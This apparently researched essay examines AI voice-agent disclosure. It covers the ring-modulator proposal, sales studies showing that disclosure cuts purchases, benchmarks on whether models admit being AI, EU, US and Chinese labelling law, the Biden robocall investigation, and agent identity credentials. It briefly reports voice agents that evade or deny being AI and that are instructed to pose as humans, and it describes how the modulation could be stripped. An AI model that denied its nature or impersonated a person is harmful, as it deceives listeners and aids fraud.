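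Fraudsters would ignore a rule that AI voices must use a ring modulator. Schneier and Raghavan accept this, but reply that all security standards have the same limit and that most AI speech comes from companies that could comply. This answers the objection that the rule would be useless. However, the rule could also make fraud easier, because once the AI voices that follow it sound robotic, people may take a natural voice as proof that the speaker is human.

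Suppose that of 100 calls, 59 come from people, 40 from honest AI agents and one from a fraudster's AI. If all the voices sound natural, a listener who assumes a caller is human is right 59% of the time. If the honest agents switch to a robotic sound, the same assumption is right for 98% of the 60 calls that still sound natural. Listeners would then have good reason to be more confident that a natural voice is human. But the only AI left among the natural-sounding calls would be the fraudster's, and its share of them would rise from one in 100 to one in 60.

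The rule would therefore help people who want to know whether they are talking to a human, but it could hurt those who assume that human callers are honest. Spoken disclosure carries the same risk, because a caller that says nothing may also seem human. The risk would be smaller if people learned that they can't judge a caller's motives from the absence of a disclosure, since human callers can also be fraudsters.

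Modulating synthetic voices could also misidentify people who use speech aids. Someone with motor neurone disease may speak through a synthetic voice from the same company that supplies voice agents, and a modulator built into that company's service would make them sound like a robot. The company could exempt speech-aid users, but it would have to check who qualifies, and fraudsters would have a reason to apply. A spoken disclosure avoids most of this problem because the user can explain that they are a person using a speech aid.

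The robotic sound is also easy to imitate. Schneier and Raghavan recount that an actor voiced the Daleks, the robotic villains of *Doctor Who*, by speaking through a ring modulator. A person could use the same effect to pass for a bank's AI assistant.

Removing the effect is not much harder. Because the multiplier in the formula never falls below 0.8, dividing the sound by the same multiplier restores the original. An attacker would need the wave's frequency and strength, which a public standard would reveal, and its position, which a program could estimate from the recording. A fraudster could therefore remove the effect from a compliant company's voice before making a call. The proposal works as a convention among honest companies, but listeners should not treat it as a security check.

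A continuous sound has an advantage over a truthful sentence at the start because it keeps reminding listeners that the voice is artificial. A contributor to the forum discussion *What should the norms around AI voices be* argues that people are built to treat anything that seems human as human and may not be able to stop. If so, a listener can know that a voice is artificial and still respond to its apparent warmth. An experiment with truck drivers offers some support for this idea.

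### What honesty costs the caller

Companies that make sales calls have a strong reason not to disclose that a caller is AI. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from a voice bot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from INFORMS, which published the study. The human workers were either proficient or inexperienced, and the bot disclosed that it was a bot at the start, after the conversation, after the purchase decision or not at all.

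When the bot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%, so its sales rate was at most about four-fifths that of an inexperienced worker (4 × 0.203 = 0.81). Calls also became much shorter. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the bot was just as capable.

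Luo and colleagues interpret this as prejudice against machines, which suggests that disclosure can put people off a competent service. But they measure competence by the number of sales, and a caller who sells more does not necessarily serve customers better. If silence amounts to impersonation whenever the listener would have acted differently had they known the caller was a bot, then about four in five of the undisclosed bot's sales involved impersonation.

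The drop in sales was smaller among customers with experience of AI and when the bot disclosed its identity late. Late disclosure protects sales because customers have already formed an impression of the caller by then, which also makes the disclosure less useful to them. EU law rules out late disclosure for voice agents by requiring them to disclose no later than the first interaction.

A later experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, found a much smaller penalty (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*). A voice bot called 11,000 randomly assigned drivers. Announcing at the start that it was a bot reduced the probability of a response by about 11%.

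The two figures measure different things, since responding to a call doesn't commit anyone to a purchase. A driver who answers a dispatcher may also gain paid work, whereas a customer who answers a sales call may lose money. The truck drivers may also have been more used to automated calls. Disclosure probably reduces cooperation most when the caller wants something that the listener had not been looking for, which is true of many of the calls where listeners most need disclosure.

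Xu and colleagues also had the bot use filler words and interjections, which raised the probability of a response by more than 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' stated intention to accept an order by 10.1%. Drivers were also more willing to give information to the more human-sounding bot. As one would expect from the forum contributor's argument, the fillers helped even when the bot had disclosed its identity, and the platform has begun to use them. A company that followed Schneier and Raghavan's proposal would presumably lose some of these gains.

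### Asking a voice agent whether it is an AI

A listener who hears no announcement can ask whether the speaker is an AI. Two 2026 benchmarks test whether AI systems answer truthfully, but they differ in how they handle speech.

In *RealityTest* (2026), volunteers recorded their questions aloud, with the hesitations of natural speech. The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, in one of 15 speech scenarios. The instructions did not mention disclosing the model's identity. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each reply as explicitly admitting to being an AI, evading the question or explicitly claiming to be human. Its judgements agreed closely with those of people on 305 sample replies (κ = 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

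Only an explicit admission of being an AI counts towards a model's disclosure rate. This rule is sensible for phone calls, because a caller who asks "Are you a real person?" and hears "I'm here to help with your account" still doesn't know the answer. However, an average disclosure rate doesn't distinguish evasions from lies, although lies do more harm.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested two voice systems, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, and several text models. To find out whether a speaker's voice affects the answer, the researchers had six synthetic voices ask each question, which turned 7,000 text tests into 42,000 voice tests. The most direct questions were ones such as "Are you an AI?" and "Are you a human?", which a truthful system can answer without inference.

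A company's instructions may matter more than a model's default behaviour, because the company can tell the model to play a human. Even then, the model may not follow that instruction. Some systems in the conversation experiment by Li, Gao and colleagues revealed that they were AI.

If a speaker says yes when asked whether it is an AI, that is good evidence that it is one, since few people have a reason to claim this falsely. A denial is much weaker evidence that the speaker is human, because a fraudster can instruct a voice agent to say no. Asking the question also doesn't establish whom an agent works for.

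### Which AI, or just an AI

The table compares the main legal rules. A rule requires "which AI" if someone must name the provider or the system.

| Rule | Must reveal "an AI"? | Must reveal which AI? | Who or what receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(1), on conversations | Yes | No | The person in the conversation |
| EU Article 50(2), on hidden marks | Yes | No | Detection software |
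| EU Article 50(4), on deep fakes | Yes | No | The listener |
| FCC ruling of 2024 | No | No, but the caller must identify itself | The person called |
| FCC proposal of 2024 | Yes | No | The person called |
| California's bot law | Yes, for some online sales and election messages | No | The user |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Yes | Yes, both provider and system | Detection software |
| China's audible labels | Yes | No | The listener |
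| China's labels in file metadata | Yes | The provider, by name or code | Software |

Wherever the law requires a company to identify the AI, it allows the information to stay hidden from the ear.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Any company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider, so a bank may have this duty even when it rents the voice and language model. Providers outside the EU must also comply if people in the EU use their system's output.

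The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission reads the article but do not bind the courts. For phone calls and other voice services, the Commission expects an explicit spoken statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". Tones may support the statement but are not enough by themselves. A notice in the terms and conditions, an inaudible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough either.

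One clear statement that the voice is AI will usually be enough. The Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including financial advice, complaints handling and conversations with AI companions or vulnerable people. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or the exchange suggests that the person is probably confused. The Commission also wants AI agents to name the person they act for.

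Article 50(1) makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission limits this to cases in which almost no doubt remains, so general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. The exception covers code review tools for professional developers and home appliances that answer only questions about their own operation, but not helplines.

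Under the guidelines, a robotic voice counts as evidence that it is obvious the speaker is an AI. But a provider cannot rely on the exception for obvious cases if its audience includes children, elderly people or others to whom this is less obvious, and a bank's callers include all of these. A bank that used Schneier and Raghavan's ring modulator would therefore still need the spoken disclosure.

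The duty applies only when a person interacts directly with an AI, not when an employee uses an AI tool while talking to a customer. Bank of America customer service staff whose software suggests next steps would therefore not have to disclose it under this rule. The duty still applies if a human could take over from the AI. The exceptions also cover systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, but not a police hotline where the public reports crime to an AI.

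Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark it in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement. The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI had no grace period.

Live AI-generated speech can go unmarked if nobody records or shares it, marking is not technically feasible, and the listeners know that it is AI-generated. The Commission gives video games and virtual reality as examples. A bank that records its calls would have trouble meeting the first condition. Speech aids that turn a disabled person's words into a customised synthetic voice are exempt because they do not change the person's intended meaning.

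The marks need not identify anyone. The Commission says they concern how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark content. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

### The EU code of practice

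Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules on hidden marks and deep fakes, but the code does not cover the duty to announce an AI in conversation. Independent experts published it on 10 June 2026, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says the code will be reviewed at least every two years.

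Signatories must mark ordinary audio files with both signed metadata and an inaudible watermark. The metadata must state that AI generated or altered the file. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage signatories to add the system's name, the provider and the time, and they leave the model's identifier and version optional.

Each signatory must nevertheless offer a tool that checks whether content came from its own system. A positive result therefore usually identifies the provider even if the mark contains no name. The difficulty is knowing which tool to try. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and the code lets them choose among four approaches:

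- a standard way for programs to send a file to the right detectors;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the audio, which shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others;
- another solution that works comparably well.

Someone with a suspicious voicemail should then less often need to try one website after another. A signpost might also reveal the provider before anyone runs the detector, unless several providers share the same signpost. The watermark still has to survive until someone checks for it, and the code requires it to withstand recompression, voice enhancement and re-recording through a loudspeaker only as far as technically feasible.

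The code's rules on deep fakes apply to deployers. The Act defines a deep fake as content made or altered by AI that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, so a realistic recorded message from the invented "Laura from the delivery company" could count as a deep fake. A podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices could also count.

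An audio deep fake must begin with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language, either in the language of the recording or in English. Long or live audio needs reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions. If the listener's device has a screen, a visual label must appear too. Signatories may use an earcon (a short, distinctive sound) instead of the disclaimer if they also teach the public what it means. The EU plans a common audio signal but has not yet produced one.

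The same tone can thus be enough for a recorded deep fake but not for a voice agent. This is partly because a podcast can explain its tone to regular listeners, while a helpline may have only one chance to inform a caller. Still, it would confuse the public to learn that a tone means AI in some places and that honest AI always says it is AI in others.

The duty to label deep fakes does not apply to someone acting in a purely personal capacity. A person who clones a friend's voice for a joke on social media does not have to label it under this part of the Act, although the provider of the cloning tool must still mark the output. Anyone who regularly profits from cloned voices counts as acting professionally, so in principle the duty applies to career fraudsters.

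### The United States

US federal law requires some callers who use AI voices to say who is responsible for the call, but not to disclose that the voice is AI. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC ruled in a declaratory ruling of 8 February 2024 that this includes AI-generated human voices. Callers who use such voices therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent and must state at the beginning of the call which business, individual or other entity is responsible for it.

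"Hello, this is Fairbank" could satisfy that requirement even if the recipient never learned that the voice was synthetic. The ruling also covers only calls that a company places, so it doesn't protect a customer who rings the bank and reaches a voice agent. In June 2025, the Supreme Court weakened the ruling's authority in court when it decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts hearing private lawsuits need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act.

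In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose at the start of each call that they were using AI-generated technology. Anyone asking for consent to call would also have to say that it covered AI-generated calls. The proposal included an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to make calls. It would not require callers to name the AI system. The commission had not adopted the proposal by autumn 2025, and its existing 2024 ruling did not give recipients a right to the disclosure.

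California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to deceive someone in California about its artificial identity in order to promote a sale or influence a vote, but clearly disclosing that it is a bot removes liability. The law covers bots that communicate online, which it defines in terms of public websites and applications, so it could apply to a voice bot inside a shopping app but probably not to an ordinary phone call. It does not require the bot to name its provider.

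Since January 2025, a separate California rule has required companies that play prerecorded messages through automatic dialling equipment to tell the recipient if the message uses an AI-generated voice. They must do so in the live announcement that precedes the message. Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked at the start of certain high-risk interactions, and must do so aloud if the exchange is spoken. Neither state requires the disclosure to identify which AI system is being used.

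California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, goes further. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the day that Article 50 began to apply. It covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available to the public in California. These companies must put a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio that their systems create. To the extent that this is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure has to convey:

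- the provider's name;
- the name and version number of the system;
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content;
- a unique identifier.

The hidden mark must therefore name both the provider and the system, whereas the EU's code makes those names optional. A short watermark could not hold all this information, but the Act allows the mark to link to a permanent website that provides it.

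Providers must also offer a free public tool that reads these disclosures. They must let users add an audible or visible label, but users don't have to add one, and fraudsters won't. The required names identify the company that built the generator, not the business that used it, so recordings from two banks that rented the same voice would carry the same names. The unique identifier could distinguish the recordings but would not show the public which bank had made them.

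### China

China combines audible and hidden labels. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to services including those that synthesise or imitate voices. For audio, the provider must add a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle, or show a prominent notice in the interface. The accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

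China has a standard tone for labelling AI audio, a Morse code rhythm that its rules accept without any spoken words, while the EU still has no standard tone. Listeners who know Morse code might work out what the rhythm means, but others need someone to explain it. A label at the end of a recording comes too late for a person who has already acted on the message, whereas EU law requires disclosure by the time of first exposure.

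The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes a statement that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them, so the provider's identity may be lost when someone converts the file or plays it over the phone. Unlike California's Act, the Chinese rules do not require the system's name and version.

Platforms that distribute content must check files for the metadata and label them in one of three ways. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform tells the public so. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself detects traces of AI generation, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated. These labels tell listeners something about the strength of the evidence, which a single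 "AI" tone cannot do.

A user can ask a provider for a file without the audible label. The provider may agree after making clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or conceal the labels. A fraudster can ignore that prohibition, but the provider's record may help investigators find the person who asked for the unlabelled voice.

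## Holding someone accountable for what a voice agent says

Accountability means being able to trace a voice to a person or organisation that must answer for it. This takes evidence connecting the voice to them, and a law or contract that makes them responsible. China's rules, for example, require providers to keep a record of who asked for an unlabelled voice, so that investigators can find that person later.

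### Who holds the records

| Link | Who holds the records | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The listener, if there is a recording | The words and the sound |
| Generator | Forensic laboratories with samples from many systems | Which system probably made the sound |
| Provider | The company that runs the generator | The account that produced the clip and how its holder paid |
| Deployer | The company that put the agent on the phone | The agent's instructions, its language model and any transcript |
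| Principal | Whoever the agent acts for | The order or contract behind the call |

Phone companies and calling services also keep records of who placed the call. These can lead to the same principal without any analysis of the sound.

When a customer complains that a bank's assistant promised a refund, the bank usually has the best evidence. The voice company may never have known why the agent said what it did. A customer who did not record the call has to rely on the records of the bank they are complaining about.

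The deployer and the principal can be different parties. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission treats a company as a deployer if it takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and for how it is used, even without technical control. A business that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, even though the advertisement is made on its behalf. Companies that only transmit other people's AI content are not responsible under the Act either, which seems to exclude phone carriers. But carriers' records can matter more than anyone else's, as they did in New Hampshire.

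### The New Hampshire robocall

On 20 January 2024, three days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. Just over an hour later, the magician sent back two versions of the message in a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice, made with ElevenLabs' software. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs these events from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer, who said he had included the word "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase. The message told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November.

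On Sunday evening a calling company delivered the message in 9,581 calls, most or all of them within about an hour. The calls displayed the phone number of the treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name. Kramer had found the number in public election filings and chosen it deliberately. The recording told people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. Several did, and the treasurer worked out what had happened and reported it to the state attorney general's office the next morning. Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the call because the number was fake.

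Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, named the generator four days after the calls. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) explains that the company's software removed silence and noise from a 39-second clip, reduced the sound to telephone quality and scored 155 short segments. It then compared the clip's traces with those of 122 text-to-speech systems and gave a 99% likelihood that the source was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components". The finding would therefore also fit a different service built from the same components.

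When journalists ran the phone recording through ElevenLabs' own classifier, it gave a 2% likelihood that the clip was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs, but it gave 84% for Pindrop's cleaned-up version, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*. An unnamed source told the journalists that ElevenLabs had traced the clip to its creator and suspended the account. ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, but it was unclear whether the company had given the card details to the state's investigators.

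The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium designated under US law to trace illegal calls, followed the calls back through the companies that had handled them and found that many originated on the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, an affiliated company that had used Life's equipment to send the calls. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer.

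This chain of customer records was the decisive evidence identifying Kramer. Life's 7 February answer to the FCC's subpoena named him as the client more than two weeks before the magician spoke publicly and Kramer admitted responsibility. The audio analysis was faster, but it led to a company with many users. Even the right ElevenLabs account would have pointed first to the magician, who, according to Kramer, did not know how the recording would be used. The audio evidence was more useful for proving intent, because the script and the payment showed that Kramer had ordered the imitation.

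Lingo signed 3,978 of the calls with a level A attestation, which vouched for its customer's link to the displayed number. It first said its switch had signed the calls by mistake, then said it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes the evidence for that verification as a one-page form from 2021, on which Life had ticked a box to say that it would identify its customers and their numbers. Nobody had checked this particular number. The false attestation made other carriers less likely to block the calls.

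### Who paid

| Party | Part in the calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Ordered the recording and the calls | $6 million FCC penalty, which he refuses to pay; acquitted of all criminal charges; $22,500 civil judgment, which he also refuses to pay |
| Lingo Telecom | Signed 3,978 calls at level A | Agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more thoroughly |
| Life and Voice Broadcasting | Sent the calls | Consent judgment in the civil case |
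| ElevenLabs | Provided the generator | Reportedly suspended the account |

The FCC set Kramer's penalty at $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled it because the conduct was serious. The violation was displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The cloned voice helped prove the intent, but a human mimic using the same number could have received the same penalty.

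Kramer may never have to pay the FCC's penalty. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), a case about phone companies' handling of location data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that such penalty orders do not by themselves create an obligation to pay. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove its case to a jury. The FCC seems to have used the same procedure against Kramer, so the government would have until September 2029 to sue him.

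The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of the 22 counts it decided. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that Kramer admitted organising the calls, so nobody disputed who was behind them. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared himself a candidate there.

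The League of Women Voters and three voters fared better in a civil suit. Kramer did not appear, and in November 2025 a federal judge awarded each voter $7,500 and banned Kramer from doing the same thing nationwide (Insurance Journal, 2025). Life and Voice Broadcasting settled separately and acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", according to the League of Women Voters.

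Investigators identified the principal in under three weeks, but the largest sum anyone agreed to pay came from a carrier, Lingo. The FCC regulates Lingo's ongoing business and had warned that other carriers could refuse its traffic, while Kramer could ignore the agency.

The case involved a recording of words a person had written. If a voice agent composes its own replies, investigators would also need its instructions and a transcript to work out whether the principal ordered a false statement or the model made it up.

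### What a provider's account records offer a victim

ElevenLabs says its systems can trace audio to the user who generated it, and the suspended account suggests this can work in practice. But the public detector does not name that user. Fletcher describes tracing as a way for the company to take "appropriate action" and does not mention giving a victim the account holder's name. There is good reason for caution, since otherwise anyone could unmask a stranger by uploading a clip and claiming to be a victim.

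Identifying the AI system behind a voice helps a victim mostly indirectly. The provider can close the account, which may protect the next person, and preserve the records until the police or a court asks for them. But the account may be under a false name or paid for with a stolen card, and if the fraudster ran the model on their own computer, there is no account to find.

A victim also needs a recording, and people who take a frightening live call seldom have one. The New Hampshire investigation also had unusual resources, with the FCC working with the state attorney general, a task force of 51 attorneys general, the US Justice Department and the traceback consortium. Deborah Del Mastro, who lost $5,400 to a caller with what sounded like her daughter's voice, could hardly expect the same effort. If the call had entered the US from abroad, a traceback might have reached only the carrier that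 brought it into the country.

### Telling the listener who the agent acts for

A disclosure at the start of a call could tell the listener who is responsible before they act, whereas an investigation starts after the harm. The European Commission says in paragraph 31 of its guidelines that agents must be designed to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Its reasons are the delegation of authority and accountability for an agent's actions. The rule covers agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things, including those that work through other agents. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will meet people, it should instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them.

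The second half of that sentence goes further than Article 50(1), the law the guidelines interpret, which requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that naming the principal is good practice rather than a duty. The duty falls on the provider, who often does not know the principal when it sells the agent. In practice, the provider would have to build an agent that can't make calls until its user has supplied a name.

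An agent can also state a false name. The Commission therefore suggests that agents disclose their identity verifiably where feasible, using electronic attestations (signed digital statements) of their identity, attributes and authorisations. An EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for holding official documents in digital form, could store these attestations, as could the European Business Wallet, a proposed equivalent for companies.

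### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about it available to anyone who deals with it. The IDs are meant to help an investigator who doesn't know whom to investigate after an incident, or a user who doesn't know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where systems make financial transactions or contact real people. A voice agent on the phone always talks to real people, and sometimes makes financial transactions too.

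An ID for the model alone would not be enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) requires an identifier to take different values for any two distinct agents:

id(x₁) ≠ id(x₂) whenever x₁ ≠ x₂.

A hash of a model's weights or a version number can't identify a single agent, because every agent built on the same release shares it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* calls such attributes partial identifiers. If two banks rent the same model, their agents would have the same hash and might also have the same voice. The paper prefers decentralised identifiers, which software generates cryptographically, without a central registry, so that no two should be the same. But anyone can generate one, so it still needs a trustworthy statement about who is responsible for the agent.

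*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes linking each action to the agent and its user, developers and deployer, with further details on an "agent card". Other schemes focus on delegation, letting users set explicit permissions for their agents and keeping a log that others can audit. A restaurant could then check, for example, whether an agent may commit its user to a €50 deposit. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that all of these frameworks were at an early stage and that it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

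### How a bank's credential could work

The Commission names the wallets but does not set out a procedure for a phone call. Suppose that a bank called Fairbank wants its voice agent to prove whom it acts for. With standard digital signatures, the process could go like this:

1. **Issue.** An approved issuer checks Fairbank's company records and signs an attestation that a certain cryptographic key belongs to Fairbank. With that key, Fairbank signs a second attestation for the agent's own key, stating that the agent may discuss card services on its behalf until the end of the month.
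2. **Presentation.** When the agent rings a customer, its software sends both attestations over the internet to a wallet app on the customer's phone.
3. **Checking.** The app checks both signatures and looks for the issuer on a trusted list. It then sends the agent's software a random number to sign. A correct signature shows that the software holds the agent's key and has not merely copied the attestations.
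4. **Revocation.** If someone steals the agent's key, Fairbank adds the second attestation to a public list of cancelled ones. The app consults that list before showing a result.

The app also has to link this proof to the voice on the call. It could display two random words for the assistant to say. A fraudster might try to defeat this by ringing Fairbank's real assistant, posing as the customer, and repeating the assistant's words to the real customer on another line. Fairbank could prevent this by sending proofs only for calls it places to the customer's number on file. Customers who ring the bank do not need the proof, because they chose which number to dial.

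Revolut's app already gives its customers much the same assurance, but a shared credential would let one app check any caller, including an agent that phones a restaurant for someone the restaurant has never heard of. Someone on a landline could not use it during the call, and calling the bank back would be simpler than looking up a credential afterwards.

### Objections and replies

Someone who has an agent ring a clinic or a debt adviser may want to stay anonymous at first. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. The usual response is selective disclosure, in which an agent reveals only the attributes a situation calls for. The agent could prove that it acts for a real adult whose name is held by the issuer of its ID, and the issuer could release the name under a court order. Using a new identifier for each call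 would also stop recipients from linking their records through the identifier.

Selective disclosure can still identify an agent, even if each detail it reveals is harmless. If one agent in a hundred has each of three independent attributes, only one in a million has all three. The Commission also wants agents to name the person they act for, which fits poorly with selective disclosure. A reasonable compromise would be to require agents to give that name if they ask for money or personal information, and to let others withhold it.

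Registration, key management and audits cost a two-person company proportionately more than they cost a bank. Limiting IDs to high-impact uses, as Chan's group suggests, would spare many small developers but not those who make phone agents, because their products contact people by design. A better answer is that platforms could handle most of these tasks. A company that already sells voices, phone lines and hosting to thousands of deployers could also issue credentials, though it would have to check its customers more carefully than Lingo checked Life.

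Anyone can run a downloadable model without registering it, and a fraudster would do so. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that a service that deals only with agents can refuse those without an ID, but that this is harder for a service that also deals with others. People answering the phone face the harder case because they also get calls from humans, who have no agent ID. A call without an ID could come from a neighbour or a fraudster's bot.

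Requiring callers to prove whom they represent avoids this problem. Anyone, human or machine, who claims to be calling from Fairbank should be able to prove it, and customers can distrust anyone who can't. No registry of models is needed. This approach doesn't help with callers who claim to be "Laura from the delivery company" if the company has no credentials, or with callers who claim to be relatives in distress.

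**Stolen credentials.** A thief with the agent's key could pass every check until Fairbank cancelled it. Credentials that expire quickly and keys locked in secure hardware reduce the risk, but cancellations also need to take effect quickly. The New Hampshire calls took about an hour, and the treasurer reported them the next morning. An app that updated its list of cancelled credentials once a day would have accepted a stolen one throughout the calls. A careless issuer is at least as dangerous as a thief, because its false statements carry a genuine signature, as Lingo's did.

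A valid credential shows whom an agent acts for, but not whether what it says is true. Fairbank's real assistant could quote the wrong fee, and a swindler could register a company and obtain a credential for its agent. In either case, the customer would at least know which company was behind the agent, and that company could not easily deny it. The customer would still need a recording to prove what the agent said.

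How useful that identification is depends on the principal. A bank has a licence, assets and a reputation to protect, so a customer who can prove the bank's agent misled them has a good chance of redress. Kramer was identified and admitted what he had done, but still said in December 2025 that he would not pay the three voters.
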